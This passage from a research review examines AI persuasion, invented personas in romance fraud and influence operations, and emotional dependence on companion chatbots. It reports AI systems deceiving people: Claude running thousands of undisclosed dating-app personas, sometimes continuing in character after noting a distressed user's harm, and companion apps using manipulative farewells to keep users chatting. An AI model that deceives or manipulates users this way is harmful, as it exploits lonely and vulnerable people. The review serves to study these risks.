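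The experiment can't show that invented identities persuade people, because the team randomised what the model knew about the target, not who the account claimed to be. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that the released comments don't show which condition each one came from. Comparing the comments that claimed an identity with those that didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because a post about assault invites such claims far more than a post about supermarket chicken, and people may be harder to persuade on one subject than on the other.

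The comparison with humans also has problems. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, dropping those that were later deleted, and people may delete a post because of how the argument went. The human figure includes every hasty direct reply, while the AI posted the best of sixteen drafts, usually soon after the post appeared. The team reports that allowing for the timing didn't change the result. Forum members also asked how the researchers knew they weren't arguing with bots. A delta is a public gesture on a forum where people go to have their views challenged, so it may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

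The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or a little under 8%. This rate is lower than the team's rates for its two best conditions, presumably because these totals include follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts.

The ethical objections were more serious. Nobody had consented to take part, the forum banned undisclosed AI, and the researchers had used people's old posts to guess their ethnicity and politics. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the moderators heard about it only after it ended. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The university said the researchers would not publish the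 results, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

In the team's defence, paid participants may behave differently when they know they are being watched, and the secrecy avoided that. The team also says that users never raised the possibility of AI during the experiment. But the team could have hidden the use of AI without having it pose as a rape victim, and because the design didn't isolate the effect of such identities, using them added almost nothing to scientific knowledge.

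### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The Reddit accounts usually had one comment to change someone's mind, whereas an invented friend would have months and could include its arguments in conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran the closest test of this so far. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third used an ordinary chatbot, but the third then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

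Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

Some of the 21 points would probably fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. If the same held here, about 8 points would remain, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved.

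The covert chatbot may have failed because its users rarely saw its arguments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may hardly ever give it an opening to discuss economic policy. Subtle arguments may also be weak even when people receive them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models explicitly instructed to argue for a side changed people's opinions, while chats that only gave information had no detectable effect.

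Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This would help explain why, as Tadepalli (2026) observes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, AI beats the best human persuaders in studies but has had little visible effect outside them.

The result is partly reassuring about slow influence through a trusted persona. It's good evidence against the idea that weeks of ordinary chat with an AI will gradually change someone's politics without their noticing. The invented character's advantage in the earlier worked example depended on influence growing with time, but here eight weeks produced very little influence.

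But the participants were using an assistant, and the experiment wasn't designed to make them attached to it. A companion can bring up economic policy itself, by saying that something has been bothering it and asking to talk, and a person who is fond of it will probably listen. If open argument works so much better than hints, an invented friend may be most useful politically for getting someone to have the 21-point conversation. Nobody has tested whether attachment makes people more willing to have that conversation, or more likely to change their minds during it.

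The experiment also didn't involve asking for money, and influencing a financial choice may not take eight weeks. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as effective when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. The participants had no relationship with the chatbot. Attachment may matter most when someone is asked to wire savings to a stranger, which is very different from choosing a virtual fund.

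### Changing the character but not the message

To find out whether a tailored character adds influence, a researcher would have to change the apparent speaker and keep the message the same. Several studies have done part of this.

*Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of live political phone calls with 4,300 US adults, in which the AI caller was about equally persuasive with a male or a female voice. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that changed only the label on the conversation partner. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who believed their partner was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they moved further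 towards its position. Kleinert's students, by contrast, felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI. An AI label can therefore apparently reduce closeness and increase persuasion, which counts against the assumption that persuasion depends on closeness.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) had 360 people each talk to a chatbot with one of eight personalities. Each personality was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The overall personality changed how people saw the chatbot but not whether they donated to charity. People found the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent, but tended to give more after talking to them. With about 45 people for each personality, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The chatbot's wording also varied with its personality, so people didn't all get the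 same message.

All of these studies varied the character without tailoring it to individual targets. The closest test of tailoring is an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* summarises. Models wrote political arguments while playing supporters of different parties, and the arguments were no more persuasive to readers who shared the character's politics. Here too the text changed along with the character. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) varied how much a persuader had in common with its target and found the least persuasion when they had nothing in common, but the targets were also language models. The result may show only that models have learned to portray people as preferring others like themselves.

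None of these experiments gave people the same messages from either a character that suited them or one that didn't, then measured what they did. A short version wouldn't be hard to run. The retired nurse would get the same prewritten advice from either a widowed nurse or a young accountant, then decide whether to follow it. A version lasting several weeks would be harder, because a persona adapts to someone over that time mainly by changing what it says, and the experimenter can't allow that while keeping the messages the same.

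## Invented and copied identities in fraud and influence operations

Scammers have been trying out characters on people for years, though not in controlled experiments, and they presumably keep the ones that make money. So when an operation pays for one kind of identity rather than another, that is some evidence of which kind is practical, even if nobody has measured how persuasive either is.

The evidence is lopsided because it covers only detected operations. Anthropic sees the criminals who use its model, Claude, and Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, mostly sees public accounts. Victims' reports probably make copies look more common than they are, because a parent who pays a fake kidnapper usually discovers the fraud when the real daughter answers her phone, while someone with an invented partner may never discover it. Criminals also imitate each other and may stick with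 a method out of habit.

### Dating apps full of invented people

In September 2026, Anthropic described a case it calls GTG-15001. An app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to play most of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people in about 2.36 million messages.

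That is at most about 94 messages per person, or six or seven a day. Some users must have left after a few lines while others talked for hours, but Anthropic doesn't say how much the number varied. The studio also had roughly one persona for every five users. Inventing another character takes almost no work, and a dating app needs many profiles for users to swipe through.

The apps targeted people in the US. About three in four of the profiles users saw were Claude personas and the rest were real people, and users had no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users could refill by buying coins. The studio earned money from the conversations themselves, whereas the scam compounds have someone pitch a false investment later.

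The studio instructed the personas never to say they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visits, supplied recorded "video" when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

The real people were gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They hardly had to write anything, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio mainly wanted them as proof that the app had real members, since they could appear on live video and had real social media accounts.

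This is the clearest evidence so far that an invented character isn't enough when a user wants to see someone move and talk. Claude could keep up thousands of written conversations with a consistent life story, but a text-only persona has to avoid live calls, and each excuse gives the user another reason to doubt it.

The workers seem to have made the app more believable, more than any particular persona. They had their own profiles, so a call with one of them proved only that that person was real. But a user who has just seen a real woman wave at the camera has less reason to doubt the next match. This resembles borrowed trust, except that the user extends it from one stranger to another.

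The three-to-one ratio counts profiles, not messages or hours of work, and the studio may have guessed at it, so it shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much an invented character depends on real people. It also reflects the tools available in April 2026. A generated face on live video could do part of the workers' job, and the studio had presumably considered this, since it already made its avatars with an image-editing model. That it paid people instead suggests generated live video was less convincing or no cheaper. A follow from a real person's account, with old posts and actual friends, would probably be harder to fake than a face on live video.

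The case is good evidence that somebody can run invented personas on this scale, but weaker evidence that they make much money, because Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent. The studio also didn't have to search for people willing to reply to strangers, because dating app users have signed up to do that.

No single conversation revealed the fraud to the model. The instructions looked like an ordinary request to play a companion and didn't mention that users were paying or believed the members were human. In a small number of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

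### Help with the typing

A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had described a more modest service, a bot on the messaging app Telegram that sold AI tools for romance scams. The bot had over 10,000 users a month and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", meaning the most emotionally intelligent one. It used other companies' models to improve profile pictures. The bot wrote replies for different stages of a scam. In one published example, a user asks it to compliment a potential victim. It supported several languages to target people in the US, Japan and Korea, although its own messages were mainly in Chinese.

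Here a person still ran each conversation, as in the scam compounds. The bot would have been just as useful to someone posing as a real singer as to someone posing as an invented widow, so it is evidence that scammers wanted help sounding warm in a foreign language, not that they preferred invented characters to copies of real people.

Anthropic calls GTG-15001 a cousin of this case, but the later operation handed most of its conversations over to AI completely. Unlike the scam compounds, the app studio could evidently afford to do this, though it got its access through resellers and may not have paid the normal price.

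### From stolen photographs to invented faces

Graphika's *Looking for Love on All the Wrong Pages* (2025) describes romance scams from shortly before scammers commonly used AI-generated pictures. In one, hundreds of accounts posed as American soldiers. Some copied real men, from senior officials to junior servicemen with no public profile, while others attached invented names to photographs of unrelated people. Impostors copying a real soldier had to explain why he already had an account. They usually said that scammers or terrorists had taken it over, but occasionally claimed to be his identical twin.

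Another group, linked to Kenya, ran fake dating agencies that charged African women for the contact details of rich Western men. The agencies took pictures from real people's accounts and added made-up ages, jobs, religions and hobbies. They often used the same photograph with several biographies. Graphika concluded that these scammers put quantity before quality, since basic checks quickly exposed much of the deception. For example, a phone number might have the wrong country code, or a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, might find the man's real account.

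By March 2026, according to Graphika's *Fauxmantic Overtures*, scammers were increasingly using generated media and text as they moved from impersonating celebrities and stealing profile pictures to "creating richly detailed fake personas". Of all the evidence from actual fraud, this most directly fits the argument that inventing a person is easier than copying a real one.

The evidence for this finding is limited, because it comes from Graphika's internal monitoring and the report gives no counts. The one network it documents fits the description only in part. AI-generated men and women on Facebook, X, TikTok and other platforms advertised 26 niche dating sites, which redirected anyone who tried to register to one of ten other sites. One of the Facebook pages had 243,000 followers. The posts gave each invented person a location, some interests and a few wishes for a partner, which isn't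 especially detailed. Graphika doesn't describe these characters holding long conversations, and they may have been little more than advertisements. Some of the Facebook profiles also mixed generated pictures with photographs that very likely came from real users.

Still, the shift makes sense, since a generated face doesn't belong to a real person, like Hunter Bigham, whom someone could find. But some of these pictures carried the watermark of Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant, and in two Facebook groups the supposedly different people looked almost identical. Graphika thought the images were convincing at a glance but often flawed on closer inspection.

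These operations also tailored their characters, mostly to groups. The 2026 network had separate pages for people over 50, for those hoping to meet someone rich and for particular ethnic groups. The celebrity scammers of 2025 offered a Japanese musician to users in Japan and an American film star to users in the US. Some scammers also tailor their characters to individuals. In April 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), reported that romance scammers often tailored their act to a person's social media profile, according to people who had lost money. These examples don't show that a tailored character persuades better, since a page for widows may do well just because widows can find it. But tailoring a character to a group is evidently easy enough for even careless operators, and they seem to think it worth doing.

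### A real face with an invented life

An operation can also get a real person to pose for photographs instead of stealing or generating them. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) interviewed Maria, a divorced woman in Cyprus who spent nearly two years writing to "Dan, 45" on the dating site AmoLatina. Dan was supposedly a divorced Brazilian in Argentina with a finance degree and a 20-year-old son. He called her his soulmate. The site charged Maria for nearly every message, photo and video, and she says she spent $61,141 on Dan and two later matches.

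Dan sent videos in which he addressed Maria by name, but he never agreed to a live call. He said a contract prevented him from talking outside the site. When Maria complained, AmoLatina sent her a recorded video of him sitting on a bench. She eventually ran a reverse image search on his pictures and found a Brazilian model and influencer. Another of her matches had the face of an actor in queer romance films, who told her that someone had stolen his photos and identity on the platform.

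It isn't clear who wrote the messages. Maria still believes she was talking to the model, although she accepts that hired writers may sometimes have taken over. A former user of related sites has alleged in a lawsuit that the sites were full of fake profiles that used photographs of paid models. That case is now in arbitration. Social Discovery Group, the company behind AmoLatina, denies employing models or chat operators and says every profile must belong to the person who uses it.

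If ICIJ's account is right, Dan was part real and part invented, much like the scammers' versions of Bigham, but the man who played him could record new videos on request. Those videos were better proof than a stolen photograph, and they showed a real man whom Maria could try to find.

Her case also suggests that live video isn't always needed to convince someone. AmoLatina's published rules require members who use the site free to take part in video calls at least twice a month, yet none of the women ICIJ interviewed had ever done so. Maria went on paying for 20 months. She was already attached to Dan, and a recorded message was apparently enough for her, at least until there had been many excuses. The studio in GTG-15001 dealt with newer and probably less attached users, who may have needed more convincing.

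### Film stars and a false footballer

Scammers also still deceive people with copies of celebrities. TechRadar's *‘She lost a lot of money. She almost lost her house’*, from October 2026, reports on a woman who believed for a year that she was dating the singer Jon Bon Jovi, when she was dealing with a scammer who used AI. Graphika's 2025 report mentions a 53-year-old woman who reportedly lost $855,000 to a fake Brad Pitt in what she thought was a secret long-term relationship.

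The argument that a copy does best over a short time seems to apply less to celebrities, whose imitations were kept up for a year in these cases. A fan of Jon Bon Jovi has no private memories of him to test the copy against, and so is more like the strangers in Guo's experiment than the friends. A copied celebrity is therefore nearly as safe from personal questions as an invented widower, and also starts with the fan's affection. The scammer can also use the celebrity's fame as a reason to keep the relationship secret.

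Most people won't believe that a film star has fallen in love with them and needs gift cards, so a scammer who impersonates one has to find the few who will. The 2025 networks looked for them in fan groups, some of which the scammers very likely ran themselves. Rival impostors sometimes denounced each other as fakes, which probably made their claims harder to believe.

So whether a real original exists may matter less to a scammer than whether the target has ever met that person.

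Daejon Love allegedly invented an NFL career for himself and relied on the San Francisco 49ers' reputation. The case is easy to mistake for a copy, but he didn't impersonate any real player. Prosecutors in Oregon say he posed as a wide receiver for the team or as a wealthy Swiss property developer, depending on which worked better, according to *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI* (Prada, 2026). He allegedly met women on dating apps and showed them false investment profits, while an accomplice played his financial adviser. At least 26 women lost a total of $1.3 million, or about $50,000 each.

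NFL teams publish the names of their players, so a place in one should be among the easiest jobs to check. Love allegedly got round this by filling social media with pictures and stories of himself as a 49er. According to court documents, Google's AI summary then repeated the claim as fact, so a woman who looked him up could find it confirmed. AI backed up the character's story here, rather than speaking for him as in the other frauds. Love also played the character himself, so unlike Dan, he didn't have to explain why he could never appear in person.

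### Cloned voices and copied bosses

Scammers who copy someone the target knows still typically use an emergency call, like the one that cost Del Mastro about $5,400. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, calls these "distress" scams and links them to voice cloning. Victims reported losing over $5 million to them in 2025, equal to only around a thousand payments the size of Del Mastro's. The FBI adds that callers have begun to mimic a wider range of relatives and friends, in more kinds of emergency.

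Copying a boss brings in much more money on average than romance fraud. In business email compromise, a criminal breaks into or imitates a business account to get someone to send money, often in the name of a chief executive or supplier. Companies reported over $30 million in such losses involving AI from 135 complaints, or about $224,000 per complaint. Losses in the FBI's category for romance and similar frauds averaged about $30,000 across 626 complaints involving AI. This isn't a fair comparison of how persuasive the two kinds of fraud are, because a finance department can send far more money than an individual can. But the difference fits the idea that a copy is most useful when the target is already used to obeying the person being copied.

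### What the loss figures count

Neither the FBI nor the FTC publishes separate figures for money lost to invented characters and money lost to copies of real people. This is because they sort fraud by the kind of relationship or organisation the scammer claimed, and each category can include both invented characters and copies.

| Category | Reported US losses in 2025 | Identities it can include |
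|---|---|---|
| FBI, investment | $8.65 billion | Invented friends and advisers, copied celebrities |
| FBI, business email compromise | $3.05 billion | Mostly copied bosses and suppliers |
| FBI, confidence and romance | $929 million | Invented partners, copied celebrities, copied relatives |
| FBI, government impersonation | $798 million | Real officials and invented ones |
| FTC, all imposter scams | $3.5 billion | Banks, officials, romantic partners and others |
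| FTC, romance | $1.47 billion | Invented partners and copied celebrities |

The FBI's definition of confidence and romance fraud covers anyone who believes they are in a "family, friendly, or romantic" relationship and is tricked into sending money or something else of value. It explicitly includes the grandparent scam, in which the caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. Scams involving the woman on the oil rig and a cloned grandson are therefore counted in the same total. Del Mastro's case might not be included, since the FBI counts threats of physical harm as extortion.

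Each complaint also has only one crime type, and romance baiting ends in a false investment, so many of these cases probably appear under investment rather than romance. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for $7.2 billion, and the FBI says organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of it. If invented companions were behind a quarter of that sum, they would have cost people $1.8 billion, nearly twice the total for the romance category. But cryptocurrency investment fraud also includes investment clubs that use generated videos of real celebrities and executives, and the FBI doesn't say what share of the losses they account for.

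Complaints that mentioned AI came to 22,364, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million in investment fraud and $19 million in confidence and romance fraud. The distress scams seem to be part of the $19 million, in which case copied relatives made up about a quarter of it. These figures don't settle the matter either, because they include only complaints that mention AI and so probably leave out far more invented partners than cloned relatives. A mother who knows that her daughter was safe at work has good reason to suspect a cloned voice, while someone who received months of affectionate texts can't tell whether a person or a model typed them.

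The FTC's romance scam total comes from ICIJ, which gives over 70,000 reports for 2025. The FTC says that reported romance scam losses rose 22%, though its notice gives the total as "$1.48 million", evidently a mistake for "billion". The notice also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which must be the median, because $1.47 billion divided among 70,000 people is about $21,000 each. So half the people who reported a romance scam lost roughly $2,000 or less, and a much smaller number lost enough to raise the average to about ten times the median.

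In June 2026 the FTC put reported fraud losses for 2025 at about $16 billion, the highest on record. It divides imposter scams partly by whether the scammer claimed to represent a business (nearly $1 billion) or the government ($920 million). These categories don't help much in telling invented identities from copied ones, because someone posing as an officer of a real bank copies the bank but may well invent the officer.

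All these totals are too low, because most victims never complain. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. People who have lost a large sum may be more likely to report it, and people who feel ashamed of loving a scammer may be less likely. An extra question on the complaint form, about whether the victim already knew of the person the scammer claimed to be, would separate most invented characters from most copies of real people.

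### Invented political personas

Political operations need less proof that a character exists. An account that complains about energy prices can look like any other citizen's, and few readers would ask its owner for a video call. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 invented accounts on Facebook and X for clients with different political aims. Claude wrote comments in character and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, and the operators seemed to care more about keeping the characters active for a long time than about virality.

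In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University made public documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the researchers, GoLaxy had built a system to collect data on individuals and send them messages written for each of them through lifelike invented accounts. They also reported that the company had run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan and had gathered profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. The researchers found no sign that GoLaxy had used the system against Americans, and GoLaxy denied their account. The documents may also exaggerate what the system can do, especially if they were written to win customers.

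Copying a real person can be useful in these operations when the target is one important person. In May and December 2025, the FBI warned that somebody was impersonating senior US officials in malicious messages. An official is more likely to answer a colleague than a stranger. The general public has no single person whom everyone trusts, so a campaign aimed at it may gain more from inventing many neighbours than from copying one minister.

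It is uncertain how much invented characters help influence operations. Anthropic could count the accounts that interacted with the service's characters, but not how many people changed their minds. In Velez's experiment, covert argument barely changed participants' views, even though they used the chatbot regularly. Someone who scrolls past an invented neighbour's comment on energy prices gives it much less attention than those participants gave the chatbot.

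## Emotional dependence on characters known to be artificial

Some users of companion apps become very attached to the characters, even though they know from the start that the characters are artificial. The studio behind GTG-15001, by contrast, had to hide that its personas were automated.

In 2023 a software engineer described falling in love with a character called Charlotte over several days. The engineer had worked in the industry for more than ten years, followed AI safety closely, and had thought of language models as a stupid sort of autocomplete. The engineer had instructed a model to play Charlotte as an advanced AI and an ideal girlfriend. The character was sarcastic and good at arguing. She asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for someone's entertainment, and the engineer began planning a better system that could remember her.

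The engineer never believed that a human was typing, but decided that the machinery didn't matter because a human personality is also a kind of character, running on a brain. They credited Charlotte with the clever replies and blamed the software for the bad ones, which they could regenerate. A user who keeps only the best of several replies is partly writing the character.

The attachment weakened when the engineer restarted the chat and Charlotte cheerfully explained how she manipulated people. Charlotte later warned that people often fall for an idealised AI and that it usually ends badly, so the character that helped create the attachment also helped end it. This is one person's account of their own feelings, so we can't tell from it how many other engineers have had similar chats and felt nothing. But it does show that understanding how a model works doesn't always protect people from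 becoming attached to it.

### Chatbots as fictional characters

The philosopher Tom Roberts suggests that people can love something they know isn't a person because those who talk to a chatbot often make believe that it has thoughts and experiences, as they do with a character in a novel. In "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds", a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Roberts also questions whether chatbots have minds at all. Perception, emotion and a sense of one's own body all seem to depend on having a living body, according to the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*.

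Unlike a novel reader, a chatbot user takes part in the story and helps write it. The chatbot also mixes real things with imaginary ones. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, applied the idea to what people imagine a chatbot is doing when they aren't talking to it.

Roberts thinks this explains why people can be fond of a chatbot and still have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off. Roberts says in the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* that users know "little is at stake, morally speaking".

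If Roberts is right, telling users that a character is artificial will do little to prevent attachment, because they already accept that it is. People cry at films although they know the dying man is an actor. Disclosure would still help anyone who had misunderstood, and Kleinert's students did feel somewhat less close to a partner labelled as an AI. But Roberts's main worry is that a chatbot, unlike a film character, can comment on this morning's news. A user may only be pretending that the chatbot is a real friend, yet sincerely follow its advice. A warning about how reliable the advice is might therefore be more useful than a reminder that the friend is software.

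*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025), a reply to chatbot fictionalism, accepts that the view offers some insight but denies that it removes the worries about dependency and exploitation. That seems right, since people can also become dependent on video games they know are fictional.

The claim that users have few qualms is also doubtful for the most attached users. De Ruiter (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, interviewed 11 Replika and ChatGPT users twice each. Eight considered their relationship with their companion romantic. Some felt guilt or remorse about how they had treated it, though users also went back to seeing the companion as software when something went wrong. De Ruiter looked for people whose companion was important to them, so the interviews don't show how common such guilt is. Roberts could answer that people feel guilty inside games too, but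 then pretence wouldn't explain why most users feel no guilt.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, so their owners have a reason to keep conversations going. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots instead of closing the app. In three collections of conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, and the share was above half in some of the longest ones.

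The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. It exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to these farewells, or 37%, used at least one of six manipulative tactics. An earlier version of the paper put the figure at 43%. The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. Replies on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, used none of the tactics.

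So a companion doesn't have to behave like this, but the audit can't show whether the other companies intended it. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have been designed as possessive lovers. A language model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might also produce a clingy goodbye without anyone asking for it.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

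| Reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

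The paper's headline result is that these replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. This figure makes the effect sound larger than it was, because most people who got a neutral goodbye sent nothing more. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 extra seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered Jessie. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after 8 p.m.

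Guilt explained none of the effect, which fits Roberts's account. But people have little to feel guilty about after 15 minutes with Jessie, and de Ruiter's interviewees had known their companions for far longer. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, which shows that people can become curious without being attached to the character. The experiment didn't test whether "I need you" would work better on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

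The hint also did the company the least harm. People recognised it as manipulative, but it didn't make them any more inclined to quit or to warn others. It made up only about a sixth of the manipulative replies in the audit, which is some evidence that the companies hadn't carefully tuned their characters' goodbyes to keep people talking.

None of this measures dependence. The participants were leaving because their session was over, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone wanted to talk to Jessie the next day.

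### Models made to seek a relationship

One of the largest trials so far examined repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later.

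The researchers controlled how much the AI sought a relationship by using a *steering vector*, a set of numbers applied to the model's internal activations. Adding the vector made the model warm and chatty, with simulated emotions and claims of personal experience, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They tested five strengths. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and gave some of the models a memory of earlier chats.

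People at first found the warmer models more engaging, by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4. Over the same month, people became sadder about the conversations ending, more so with the warmer models. Those who had talked to a warmer model also expressed about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with addiction.

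Attachment was highest with moderately warm models, and the warmest ones put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was closest to this moderate level. Someone trying to make people dependent would therefore do better with a fairly friendly character than with one that constantly declares its love.

The model's memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes. People still found a warm model without memory more personalised than a cold one. As in the persuasion experiments, information about the person seems to have added little.

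At the end of Kirk and colleagues' study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. This may partly be good manners, but the odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after one conversation. The study also estimates that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that their sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would have fallen into this group if everyone's ratings had drifted up and down at random. The comparison between models is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model rather than a cold one, and one extra person for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

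Over four weeks, the warm models neither improved nor harmed people's mental health or social lives compared with the cold ones, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small effects. People felt a little better right after talking to a warm model, but this wore off over the weeks. Those who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues think these people missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed, because their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one conversation.

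Everyone in the trial knew they were talking to an AI. But after a month with a warm model, people were more inclined to think that AI systems in general are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect. Even when people know a character is artificial, talking to it over time can gradually change what they think that means.

### Companions and loneliness

Many people use AI companions because they are lonely, so a fair assessment has to consider whether companions help. De Freitas's review describes research in which talking to a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and a six-week study of a wellness app that found gains. In another study it covers, a human peer reduced loneliness more over time than a highly supportive chatbot did. These results are consistent, since a chatbot can ease loneliness and still help less than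 a person would.

The best test of a commercial companion is Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games. Overall, Replika neither improved nor damaged people's social health and relationships. Four weeks later, according to De Freitas's review, the word games were more habit-forming. This is good evidence that ordinary people who are paid to try a companion don't quickly get hooked on it, but people who seek one out may react differently.

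Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported that it had a bigger impact on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano see this as a possible cause for concern. But their measure of impact included both helpful and harmful effects, and people who expect a companion to affect them may both see it as humanlike and report an effect.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by OpenAI and MIT, which asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some typed, while others talked to either a neutral or an expressive voice, and the researchers also varied the topics. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. The preregistered questions in OpenAI's companion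 paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), all compare one kind of chatbot or conversation with another, and the trial was not designed to test whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. However, the researchers didn't assign how long people talked. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but some people may still have talked more because their month was going badly.

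In the randomised comparisons, people who talked to the expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed, after allowing for time spent, and those who discussed personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own. The differences were small. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so few had much chance to become dependent on it.

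There is too little evidence to say whether artificial companions make older people less lonely. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 190 participants. On average, loneliness fell by a fairly large amount, but the margin of error ranged from a huge improvement to a serious worsening. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study in which 30 older adults living alone had a care robot. Their loneliness and depression improved compared with 30 who didn't have one. A physical robot may help in ways that a character on a phone can't.

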